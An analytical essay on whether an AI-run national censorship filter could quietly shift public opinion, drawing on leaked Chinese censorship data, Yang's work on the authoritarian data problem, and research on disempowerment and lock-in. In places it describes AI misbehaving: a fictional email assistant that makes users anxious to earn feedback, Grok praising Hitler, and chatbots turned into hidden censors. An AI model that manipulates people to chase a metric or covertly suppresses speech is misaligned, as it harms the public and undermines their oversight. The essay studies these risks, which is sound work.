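# Could a government AI content filter quietly reshape a nation's opinions?

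## What the scenario is and what it claims

Internet censorship is an authority's control over what people can publish, send or read online. Governments have long used lists of banned websites and words, and staff who delete posts. A national filter is an automated system that screens a country's online communication for the state, at network gateways, on platforms such as messaging apps, or inside chatbots. In the scenario, a government puts AI in charge of such a filter and leaves it running for years. The system determines what each citizen can read and whose messages arrive. Public opinion shifts, and the people whose views have changed attribute this to events or to their own reflection.

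The scenario combines parts that different researchers have published, mostly as warnings about AI in general. The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

### The path of a message

Suppose someone in such a country writes to a colleague about a minister. The message passes through an internet provider's equipment and a messaging platform's servers before it reaches the colleague. A filter at the provider, the platform or both can pass the message, block it, delay it, demote it or rewrite it. A delay can make an invitation arrive after the meeting. Demotion matters mostly for public posts, which stay up but might reach forty people instead of forty thousand. Rewriting requires access to readable text, so it is mainly available to platforms and chatbots, because encryption limits what a provider's equipment can read.

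The filter sorts messages with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a message is to belong to a category, such as forbidden political content. An operator sets a threshold, and the filter acts on any message that scores above it. With the threshold at 0.8, a complaint about the minister that scores 0.83 disappears and one that scores 0.79 goes through. A harmless message that the filter acts on is a false positive, and a forbidden message that it lets through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces the false negatives and adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Working systems can be adjusted in this way. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay by a former Hong Kong legislator, describes leaked material on the censorship technology that China exports, in which human analysts review the AI's alerts and adjust its sensitivity.

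Quiet suppression means reducing how many people see a message without a notice, an error or a punishment that reveals it. Law gives an example that comes close. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message appeared in the desktop version of the app but vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A sender who looked only at the desktop would have assumed the colleague didn't find the joke funny. This sender did find out and described it on X, and another user then tried the phrase and confirmed the result.

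### What AI adds to a list of banned words

The WeChat case may not have needed AI. The same phrase failed twice, as it would with a simple list of banned words. But such a list would also block a fairy tale about immortality and miss a joke that ends "see you in 2103", the year Xi would turn 150. A language model given the context can score the joke by its meaning.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could misuse the methods that keep AI systems to their makers' intentions, distinguish two ways of filtering training data. Keyword matching can remove particular facts or events, while filtering with a model can remove more abstract things, including viewpoints. If the same holds for messages, the distinction matters a good deal to the scenario, because a shift in public opinion is a shift in viewpoints, and a government could hardly write a word list for a viewpoint.

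Someone has been trying to build such a filter. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset with 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts that tell an AI how to classify and rank sensitive material in 38 categories. AI News, describing such data, lists among the targets posts that use idioms or historical analogies as veiled political criticism, which word lists miss. It also cites Xiao Qiang, a UC Berkeley researcher who examined the data, as saying that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and fine-grained. His forecast assumes that the system works, but the leak is better evidence of its developers' aims than of its performance.

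AI filters are also attractive because they can handle the volume of posts. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and Law says the large platforms turned to AI because people could not read so much by hand. A classifier can also stop a post before anyone sees it, whereas a human censor deletes it afterward.

It is unclear whether AI also reduces the number of people needed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expect it to let an ever smaller group control a population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, likewise describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. But Global Voices puts the staff of China's "public opinion monitoring" industry in the tens of thousands, and Law reports that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases. He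 also thinks it unclear whether AI has significantly cut total spending on public security. It seems safe to say that AI reduces the number of people needed per message, but a reduction in the total number is still a prediction.

### Two versions

In the deliberate version of the scenario, the country's rulers use the filter to shift public opinion. If they want less sympathy for strikers or more patience with a war, for example, the filter removes some of the content that works against that goal.

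In the accidental version, the rulers give the filter a number to improve, and improving it has effects nobody intended. A ministry might rate its filter by the count of angry posts each week. The filter can lower that count by removing angry posts, or by showing people material that leaves them too bored or too wary of one another to discuss public affairs. A system that adjusts itself to the count could drift toward the second method.

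*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them, separates these two kinds of harm. It puts harm that a state intends under "state weaponization" and harm from a system whose creators expected it to do good under "worse than expected". It illustrates the second category with a story about an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each one is wise. The assistant learns from positive feedback, which it gets whenever a user sends a suggested reply. Nervous users send more of them, so the explanations increasingly focus on how the other person might take offence. A large part of the population grows anxious and easily offended, though the company did not design the assistant to have this effect, and years pass before everyone notices the pattern.

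The story is openly fictional. It shows that the accidental version is coherent but leaves open how likely it is. A milder effect has been found in real products. Ball and Hackemann cite findings that Western chatbots censor their answers when people write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through the state's controls. The developers need not have intended this. However, no measured target drove it, so it supports only the general point that a filter can have effects beyond its operators' instructions.

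### The five claims

Both versions rest on the same five claims.

1. Reach: the filter can read, and act on, most of what citizens send and receive.
2. Influence: what it removes, hides or alters changes what people believe.
3. Concealment: the people who might object do not see this happening.
4. Dependence: the state and the public come to rely on the filter.
5. No way back: by the time anyone wants to undo the change, nobody can.

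The scenario's claim about reach has the most direct evidence, since national censorship systems already exist. Censorship in China covers both public posts and private messages, according to Law. Sania and colleagues list content moderation algorithms that censor at scale among the current uses of AI to control information. They caution that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable for them, but does not create them.

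Ball and Hackemann warn that distorted or biased chatbot answers, applied systematically, can lead to mass manipulation of opinions and preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a study of authoritarian control and innovation, describes censorship as making it harder for the public to organise and as reducing the supply of information critical of the government. A regime could make organising harder without changing anyone's opinions. People who despise a minister are no threat to him if they cannot arrange to meet. The scenario requires the stronger result, that the filter changes their opinion of him.

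Ball and Hackemann write that the methods they study could "(quietly)" turn AI models from informational tools into gatekeepers of what whole societies consider acceptable. The brackets are theirs, and they argue other points more strongly than concealment.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of dependence close to what a national filter could create. They imagine the public coming to rely entirely on fact-checking AIs, perhaps introduced with good intentions, to know what is true. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more broadly that once automated operations set the pace in the economy and the military, keeping up takes more automation, until essential infrastructure depends on AI as much as a country depends on its power grid. Dependence on a filter is less obvious than dependence on a power grid, because losing the filter would not leave people without heat.

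The last claim is that the scenario ends in lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be reversed in practice even if many people want to reverse it. In the deliberate version, this means that the public cannot make its rulers switch the filter off. In the accidental version, the rulers themselves must be unable to switch it off or never come to want to. The filter does not have to be an unstoppable technology, which Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define as one whose transforming effect no group of people could halt or reverse, even if they all agreed to. A national filter probably could not meet that standard, since a unanimous country could switch it off.

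Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could make totalitarian rule last much longer, because such regimes have often fallen at moments like a dictator's death, and an AI system does not die. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also foresee large AI systems merging with government structures and becoming the basis of a repressive state. But they expect a worldwide "computer totalitarianism" to be fragile and liable to collapse, as very complex societies often do, which would be a grim way back.

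### Why the claims have to hold together

If the next government can switch the filter off, even a well-hidden and influential one might harm the country for a decade without changing it lastingly. If any of the other claims is false, the scenario likewise becomes something more familiar. If each of the five claims had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. The 70% is an illustration that no one has measured, but the calculation shows how a scenario can be unlikely even when every step sounds likely.

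The claims are not independent, though, because the truth of one can make another more or less likely. More capable AI would increase both the filter's reach and its influence. Reach increases dependence, because a state that routes everything through one filter has more to lose by removing it. Concealment makes the scenario harder to reverse, because people do not campaign against something they cannot see. But influence and reach both make concealment harder. A large change in opinion is easier to spot than a small one, and a filter that touches everyone's messages gives everyone a chance to notice it, as the WeChat user did.

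If each of the five claims keeps its 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how they are related. It is 70% if the claims are true in exactly the same circumstances. It can be zero because the five 30% chances of failure add up to 150%, so at least one claim could fail in every case. A sounder method is to take the claims in order and estimate how likely each is given the ones before it. If reach, influence and concealment stay at 70% each, dependence is 85% likely given those three, and no way back is 90% likely given the other four, the product is about 26%. Lowering concealment to 40%, on the ground that strong influence leaves traces, reduces the product to about 15%. These inputs are also invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether a filter can be both powerful and unseen.

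### What "without anyone noticing" means

A filter's existence, its rules, and its effects on people's opinions can stay hidden from its users, the staff who run it, outside observers such as foreign researchers, or the rulers.

The scenario does not require the filter's existence to be secret, and that would be the hardest part to hide. People can know that posts disappear without being sure who is responsible, and may blame the platform's rules rather than a national filter. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) notes that, in research on Chinese attitudes to censorship, it is unclear whether users distinguished state censorship from a platform's own moderation.

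Rules are harder to keep secret from staff and outsiders because someone has to write them down, and written material can leak, as the prompts and categories did. AI changes this a little. Sania and colleagues point to black-box decision-making that resists explanation. With such a classifier, even the staff may have only the training examples and the scores, with no written rule to read.

A leak can reveal which topics the filter bans, but not how it affects public opinion. Someone has to estimate that by comparison, because there is no record of what people would have thought without the filter. Until someone does, nobody knows the effects, including the people who ordered the filter.

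Governments have always depended on intermediaries, so rulers could plausibly be ignorant of what their own filter does, even though this part of the scenario sounds the least likely. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* warns that central governments that rely wholly on regional officials or security services for information leave those services free to pursue their own agendas. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) extends this concern to software, with the example of an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients on the presumption that the system was correct. The recipients could hardly contest the notices, so the cabinet stayed insulated from the harm until its scale forced a Royal Commission, whose power to investigate from outside ended the cabinet's ignorance.

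The deliberate version therefore requires only that the effects stay hidden from users and from any outsiders those users would believe. The rulers and some of the staff know what they are aiming at, even if they cannot tell how well it is working. The accidental version also requires the staff and rulers to miss the effects for years while they watch a metric that keeps improving.

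## The case that quiet and lasting control is possible

The case that quiet and lasting control is possible combines arguments from several works. Most of them cover AI and political power in general and treat control of information as only one part of the subject.

1. Rulers have had to pay some attention to what people want, because they needed people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can take over more and more of that work, including surveillance and censorship, and it does not refuse orders out of conscience.
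3. The methods that make AI systems refuse harmful requests can also make them enforce a political line.
4. When people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it faster in the others, and no single step is alarming enough for them to stop the process.
5. A government that controls information, surveillance and force through AI can prevent the events that have brought down such governments before.

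Conclusion: a government could gain control over what its people read and believe without meeting effective resistance, and could keep that control indefinitely.

The authors argue at some length that rulers depend on people, that safety methods have a second use, and that losses spread from one part of society to another. They mostly assume that AI will become capable enough to replace people on this scale, and they argue only briefly that the control would last.

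### Rulers' dependence on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence a government openly when they vote or protest, but they also influence it by being necessary. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to run schools and extend political rights, even if its rulers value neither. According to the paper, this kind of investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

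A government that can pay its bills with oil money instead of taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites research that consistently finds weaker democratic accountability in states that live off oil.

This premise has the best evidence of any in the case, but it claims less than it might seem to. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they still depended on people. In their view, a system that depends on people leaves them some influence and eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs.

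They apply similar reasoning to ideas. An ideology needs people to believe it and pass it on, so ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, choose and spread much of what people read, an idea can keep spreading even when it harms the people who hold it. A national filter would be a simple case of this, because messages would survive if they scored below its threshold, whether or not they were useful to anyone.

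### Staff who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which police, soldiers and intelligence officers restrain a government. The government cannot treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. AI that does their work weakens both restraints. According to the paper, AI systems do not build their own power bases, engage in corruption or challenge authority out of conviction, provided they are "successfully controlled".

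The paper is about officials and security forces, but its argument seems to extend to censors, who are also staff. A human censor who reads a complaint about a hospital may have waited for hours in that hospital herself. She can let the post through, resign, or give a journalist her list of banned topics. A classifier has no such experiences and applies the same threshold to every post.

A government depends less on the cooperation of its censors than on that of its soldiers. Troops who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government within days, whereas a ministry can replace a reluctant censor by the next shift. Automating censorship would therefore mostly reduce leniency and leaks. Some staff and some risk of leaks would remain, since the leaked Chinese dataset was itself material for an automated system. A smaller staff includes fewer people who might leak, but each of them may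 be able to copy more of the system at once.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms, because even these states' severest threats cannot make an AI agent comply. A clerk who disagrees with an order may still carry it out because he is afraid, but threats won't correct a model that has learned the wrong behaviour.

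An operator who notices the fault can retrain the model, so this objection is strongest when nobody notices, as in the accidental version of the scenario. In the deliberate version, the staffing argument works only if the rulers control the system. Kulveit and colleagues state this as a condition and do not try to prove it.

### Safety methods as censorship methods

Ball and Hackemann argue that safety methods can enforce a political line. The definition of alignment they quote, making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, does not specify whose. A method that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will also train it to refuse questions about a massacre if the developers supply different examples.

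Suppose a government wants a chatbot to avoid the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers can remove the subject from the model's initial training text. This is expensive because it means training a model from scratch, but the model then cannot describe the massacre unless someone supplies the information later. They can also train an existing model to refuse, by rewarding refusals or giving it written guidelines. This costs less, but skilled users can sometimes undo or get around it. The cheapest method is to add a hidden instruction or a classifier that checks each answer. These changes take effect at once and leave the model's knowledge intact.

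Ball and Hackemann collect evidence that China uses methods of all three kinds. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text.

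All of this concerns chatbots. The closest link to a national filter is the classifier, which screens a chatbot's answers as the filter screens citizens' messages. Ball and Hackemann point out that more accurate classifiers also make censorship more effective, so research on catching dangerous answers could unintentionally improve a filter.

To assess how realistic the threat is, they cite cases rather than estimate a probability. Besides China, these include reports of governments trying to steer AI models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran; pressure from the Trump administration on American companies; and Elon Musk's changes to his chatbot, Grok. They also expect misuse to matter more as people come to rely on AI for information. In a survey of six countries, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Global internet freedom has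 declined for 15 consecutive years, according to the campaign group Freedom House.

These cases show that powerful people try to control what AI systems tell their users and can succeed, but not that users' opinions changed as a result. Grok's case also suggests that fine control is difficult. After receiving instructions to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler, which was presumably unintended.

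Ball and Hackemann consider two reasons the risk might be exaggerated. Governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, and liberal democracies have courts and laws that protect against manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that laws help only where a state is willing and able to enforce them. The point about bans seems weak, because a government that bans foreign chatbots will probably want a domestic one, and someone then has to decide what it refuses. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue, since badly aligned chatbots have also harmed people.

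### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that the parts of a society keep one another in check, and they give three replies. For example, the objection goes, the state can regulate companies that grow too powerful, and the public can turn against a state that becomes too powerful.

One reply is that the links between economy, culture and state can carry harmful influence as well as useful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Another is that protecting one part of society can expose a different part. If people ask the state to shield them from manipulative AI content, the state gains the power to decide what they may say and read. This second reply applies most directly to a national filter, which a government could introduce to provide that protection, with wide support. A third reply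 is that the pressure to replace people with AI exists everywhere at once, because companies want the profits, states want to keep up with rivals, and many individuals like the products.

In a country with a filter, workers might lose influence in a cycle. A government that needs fewer workers has less to fear from a strike, so it can suppress posts by union organisers with less risk. Other workers then hear less about labour disputes and give the unions less support. The weakened unions lose the next argument about automation, and the government needs even fewer workers.

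A toy calculation shows how much depends on these links. Suppose people's influence over the economy, culture and the state starts at 100 points in each, and would fall by 2 points a year if the three were separate. Suppose also that each loses one extra point a year for every ten points already lost in the other two together. If L is the loss so far in each domain, next year's loss so far is 1.2L + 2. After five years each has lost about 15 points instead of 10, a difference few people would notice. After ten years the loss is about 52 points instead of 20, and after thirteen it is about 97 instead of 26. But if the links work as checks, so that each domain regains one point a year for every ten lost in the other two, the loss never exceeds 10 points.

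The numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strong the links are or whether they protect or harm people on balance. They conclude that we should not assume the links will protect people. The historical cases support that conclusion, but they do not show that the links will do more harm than good.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give a reason why such control might last. In the past, people who lost influence in one domain could often make up for it in another. When economic elites captured political institutions, for example, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. AI could reduce citizens' leverage over the economy, ideas, politics and military force at the same time, leaving them no other domain in which to make up the loss. They concede that autonomous military systems are still largely in development, so the military part of this argument is mostly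 a forecast.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) raises a similar worry for different reasons. In its model, AI causes separate harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Disinformation could leave people with false beliefs or make them distrust reliable sources, so that they struggle to agree on what is wrong. Surveillance helps states identify protesters. Money protects the rich from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act. Autocrats could then gather power while the institutions that might stop them fail to coordinate.

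Bales writes about disinformation and surveillance rather than censorship as such, but a filter would fit his account. Widespread distrust would give a government a reason to install one, and the filter could then make it even harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Harms that weaken a society's ability to respond would also weaken many governments, and a weak government would struggle to run a national filter. Bales suggests that some states could become weaker while others become stronger, or that weakness could come first and make a coup possible. He assumes without argument that AI will rapidly become more capable and more widespread, and he sets aside the benefits that might offset the harms. He says he has shown only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is more likely than not.

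### Why people might not object

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice their loss of influence and stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Much of their explanation is about why the loss would be hard to stop rather than hard to notice. Their better reason for expecting little alarm is that the early stages could look like good government. Citizens might see less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, and they would still vote. Nobody would need to plan the outcome, so journalists might have no plot to expose. The researchers also admit that the loss of influence is hard to measure, because many of the systems they want to monitor have no external reference point.

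Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a fact-checking AI that is closer to a filter. An authoritarian government could design it to correct most common misconceptions but give false answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as human rights violations by certain countries. People would find it reliable on medicine or geography, so they would presumably trust it more on subjects they could not check.

Private conversations with chatbots could make this kind of bias harder to catch. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that when a newspaper slants a story, its competitors can criticise it in public, but people have no common forum in which to contest what a chatbot tells each of them. A filter that removes messages is somewhat easier to catch than a chatbot that leaves out facts, because each removed message has a sender who knows what they wrote, as the WeChat user did.

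### Why it might last

Hendrycks and colleagues make the boldest claim, that AI could let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently. They argue that an AI system, unlike a dictator, does not die, and that the group could combine persuasive AI with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Opponents could not easily build rival systems, because relatively few owners hold the data centres and computing power. A well-meaning government could also start the process by expanding surveillance and restricting powerful AI to a trusted minority to prevent terrorism and disinformation. Those measures could then help a totalitarian regime entrench itself.

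One worry is that AI could entrench values as well as power. An AI system trained in the 1960s would have learned moral views that many people now reject, and it could have preserved them for a long time if it was never updated. A filter trained on one generation's list of forbidden opinions could do the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the permanence of such a regime more as an assumption than a finding. They wrote for a wide audience in a deliberately simplified style, and they say that some of the catastrophes they outline are more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other. They list things that could go wrong but don't estimate how long such a regime would survive.

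Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state can neglect its people without collapsing once it no longer needs their work, taxes or military service, and that with good enough surveillance it can stop unrest before it grows. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, but they believe it is still possible to intervene.

But their reason requires far more automation than a filter does. A government that has automated only its censors still needs farmers, nurses and taxpayers, who can strike or refuse to pay taxes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the damage can begin well before full automation, because AI is already changing how hard it is to take part in politics and to oversee those in power. That makes some loss of influence plausible with present technology, but it doesn't make the loss permanent while the state still depends on the people it censors.

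## The case that AI filters make too many mistakes

The case for lasting control depends on the filter working, and three researchers have given reasons to doubt that it does. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that a repressive government spoils the data its filter learns from. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that even a much better filter would leave a ruler choosing between punishing too many innocent people and missing too many opponents.

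### How repression spoils the data

A classifier learns to recognise forbidden posts from a large number of posts that someone has already sorted into forbidden and permitted. Where criticising the government is dangerous, people write fewer critical posts, or write them in coded language. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. More repression leaves less useful information in the training data, so the AI performs worse.

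Suppose a thousand people in a town are angry with the mayor. Ten say so openly, forty complain about "the weather" when they mean the mayor, and the rest keep quiet. The platform deletes the ten open complaints but keeps copies as training examples for its classifier. The forty posts about the weather stay up and count as harmless in the training data. The classifier therefore learns a little about how open critics write, learns to treat the coded complaints as harmless, and has no examples from the other 950 people. If a bridge collapses and all thousand write at once, much of what they write will be unlike anything in the training data.

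According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored them with the political sensitivity model of an unnamed Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods of working censors. The AI's accuracy fell as the amount of earlier censorship and repression rose. It fell further during political crises, when a government needs its filter most. In the abstract of his 2023 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang attributes the further drop to people revealing their true preferences in a crisis.

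Farrell describes the improvement from adding more data from inside the country as negligible, even when the amount was large. This makes sense if the extra posts come from the same cautious people, who would still be hiding what they think.

This is better evidence than most forecasts about AI and censorship because it uses real posts and the company's own model. But it covers only one company's model, and it shows that accuracy is lower where there has been more repression, not that accuracy is too low to be useful. A ministry could tolerate a fall from 97% to 94%, but probably not to 60%. Yang writes in the abstract that existing repression may hamper AI, which is a milder claim than the one in a passage Farrell quotes from the paper, that bad data can cripple it. Farrell is also a sympathetic reader, having already argued against the historian Yuval Harari that AI would not rescue authoritarian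 governments from their poor information.

The data problem should be smaller for a quiet filter. People censor themselves because they expect punishment, or at least deletion. If a filter only demotes posts and nobody notices, people have no new reason to hold back, and they keep giving it honest examples. A government that adopted quiet methods after decades of open repression would have to wait for this benefit, since its citizens would already be cautious. Some people might also stop writing about politics because nobody replied, which would reduce the data even without fear.

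### What foreign posts add

If citizens won't write the missing posts, a censor can look for similar ones abroad. Yang tried this by giving the model posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, now X. Farrell reports that the model's accuracy improved significantly. Law, however, writes that in academic simulations such data did not make up for the constraint from politically biased data.

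Yang writes in his abstract that the existence of the free world "can help boost AI's ability to censor". Law's statement is about whether this gain makes up for the whole loss from repression, so the two are compatible. Suppose, with invented figures, that repression reduced a filter's accuracy from 95% to 80% and foreign posts brought it back to 88%. Farrell could call the improvement significant, and Law could say that it did not offset the damage. Yang still describes the data problem as a fundamental limitation, so he evidently does not think that foreign posts remove it.

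One reason the recovery is only partial is that people abroad write differently. Law points out that the coded speech on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Foreign workers paid to write sensitive posts also often lack the cultural knowledge to use or decode the slang. Farrell adds that uncensored conversation outside China differs from the conversation people in China would have if they were free to.

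Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the censors cannot collect more examples of coded language. This seems only half right, because plain criticism is also scarce inside China and presumably accounted for much of the improvement in Yang's model. Yang (2024) observes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that governments with little subversive text at home can gather it from democracies. That supply depends on other countries being free, and if every country ran a national filter, they would all run short of examples.

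### Whether language models escape the problem

Farrell described the Weibo test in July 2023. A model that a company already had then was probably an older kind of classifier, which relies heavily on posts its developers have labelled.

A large language model needs far fewer labelled posts to censor. Its developers have already trained it on an enormous quantity of text, usually including some from countries with open debate, and they can give it written instructions like the leaked Chinese prompts. When protesters adopt a new symbol, an official can add a sentence to the instructions the same afternoon. TechCrunch mentions that OpenAI said it had already caught multiple Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts.

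However, language models also learn from the censored Chinese text that makes some Western chatbots evasive. Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans. Yang's article compared ChatGPT's answers in Chinese and English on why Mao Zedong was a great leader, and the Chinese answer contained more praise. But a filter needs to recognise criticism, and a model that praises Mao may still be able to identify an insult to him.

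*Automating Autocracy*, Yang's dissertation, is more directly relevant. It includes experiments on commercial AI systems and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhance and constrain AI's usefulness for repression. So the constraint still seems to apply despite the change in technology, though perhaps less strongly.

Censoring AI models may also cause filters to make a new kind of mistake. A model whose training text leaves out the Tiananmen Square massacre cannot recognise an allusion to it. In Law's words, "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". A ministry would therefore need one model for the public and another, trained on less censored text, for the filter.

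Language models probably weaken Yang's finding most for ordinary criticism, which reads much the same in many countries, and least for a nickname recently invented in one city. Many filters in use are cruder than either kind of model. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* reports that Chinese platforms generally use keyword lists for automated censorship. But platforms can also buy automated censorship systems. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyses one that a leading Chinese firm developed and sells. A better model could reach many platforms quickly through such a supplier.

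Generative AI could also make a censor's work harder. The computer scientist Fang Binxing is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. In 2023 he warned that tools like ChatGPT pose a big challenge to governments, because people who turn to AI for all their answers can have their views manipulated. This is close to the risk from a government filter, except that the AI belongs to a foreign company. A chatbot also writes a new answer each time, so the censor has no fixed page to ban. Yang says that China banned ChatGPT for fear of a backdoor in the Firewall. Truex, in *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, mentions the more hopeful idea that chatbots might undermine dictatorships because they are difficult to censor.

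China's ban and its rules for domestic chatbots deal with much of this threat. They do less to stop someone from running a model on a laptop and using it to reword the same complaint fifty ways, each of which a filter would have to recognise. But a censor could use the same model to generate those versions first and train the filter on them.

### The calibration dilemma

Even with a perfect supply of examples, the ruler would still have to set a threshold for flagging content. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is too low, innocent people's grievances accumulate, useless alerts swamp the security services, and everyone learns that obedience does not keep them safe. If it is too high, opponents can organise undetected.

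The dilemma is worse when forbidden messages are rare. Suppose people in a country send 1 billion messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 is forbidden. That makes 100,000 forbidden messages and 999.9 million harmless ones. The table compares a filter that classifies 99% of each kind correctly with one that classifies 99.99% correctly.

| Messages per day | 99% filter | 99.99% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, and the filter catches them | 99,000 | 99,990 |
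| Forbidden, and the filter misses them | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless, but the filter flags them | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1% | 50% |

About 99 of every 100 messages that the 99% filter flags are harmless. In general, if p is the share of messages that are forbidden, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When s is close to 1, at least half the flags are correct only if f is no larger than about p. If one message in 10,000 is forbidden, for example, the filter must flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless messages.

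A single accuracy figure can hide all this. A filter that let every message through would be correct on 99.99% of them and catch nothing.

Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the same reasoning to people. If a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Someone then has to investigate, question or detain each person flagged. Checking a flagged message takes much less work. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each can check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. About 3,500 reviewers, far fewer than China's opinion-monitoring industry already employs, could check all 10.1 million of the day's flags.

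A second classifier could do some of this work. If it was also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the 10 million wrong flags to about 100,000 and still confirm 98,000 of the forbidden messages. In practice the mistakes would overlap, particularly if both classifiers had learned from the same censored posts. Each stage also takes time, and a messaging service that holds back 10 million harmless messages until someone has looked at them will annoy people, even if it delivers them all by the evening.

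Anastasopoulos and Lian partly recognise this, accepting that AI can filter content with predictable cues and sort leads for human reviewers. They mainly criticise using AI to predict which unknown citizens are dangerous, and a national filter could do a great deal without making such predictions.

### Health codes and blank paper

China's health codes are their main example of a threshold in daily life. During the pandemic, people received a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. The system sometimes gave people a red code by mistake, and they had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

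In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The depositors were trying to recover their money from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly treat this as damage to the system's legitimacy. But it was not a calibration error, because the software had not mistaken the depositors for infected people. Officials could have abused a more accurate version just as easily.

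Public anger at the restrictions became open protest that autumn. In October, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacked the surveillance state and "the dictator". In November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any forbidden words. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* emphasises that the movement grew over months despite heavy online censorship. On 7 December, the Chinese government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the pandemic rules.

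Anastasopoulos and Lian call such a reversal "threshold whiplash". China's central government judges local officials by how stable their areas are, so the officials tighten controls too far. When people react, the central government abruptly loosens the controls.

The White Paper protests are good evidence that a large censorship system can fail to prevent a movement, but weaker evidence of whiplash in censorship. The demonstrators were angry mainly about lockdowns, and the policy Beijing relaxed was its pandemic policy. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves report that the authorities detained or pressured some participants and suppressed public discussion of the protests. If the threshold for censoring political speech moved, it probably went down.

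A government can also survive a failure to prevent protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that Iran's AI-driven street cameras did not keep millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by using extreme violence.

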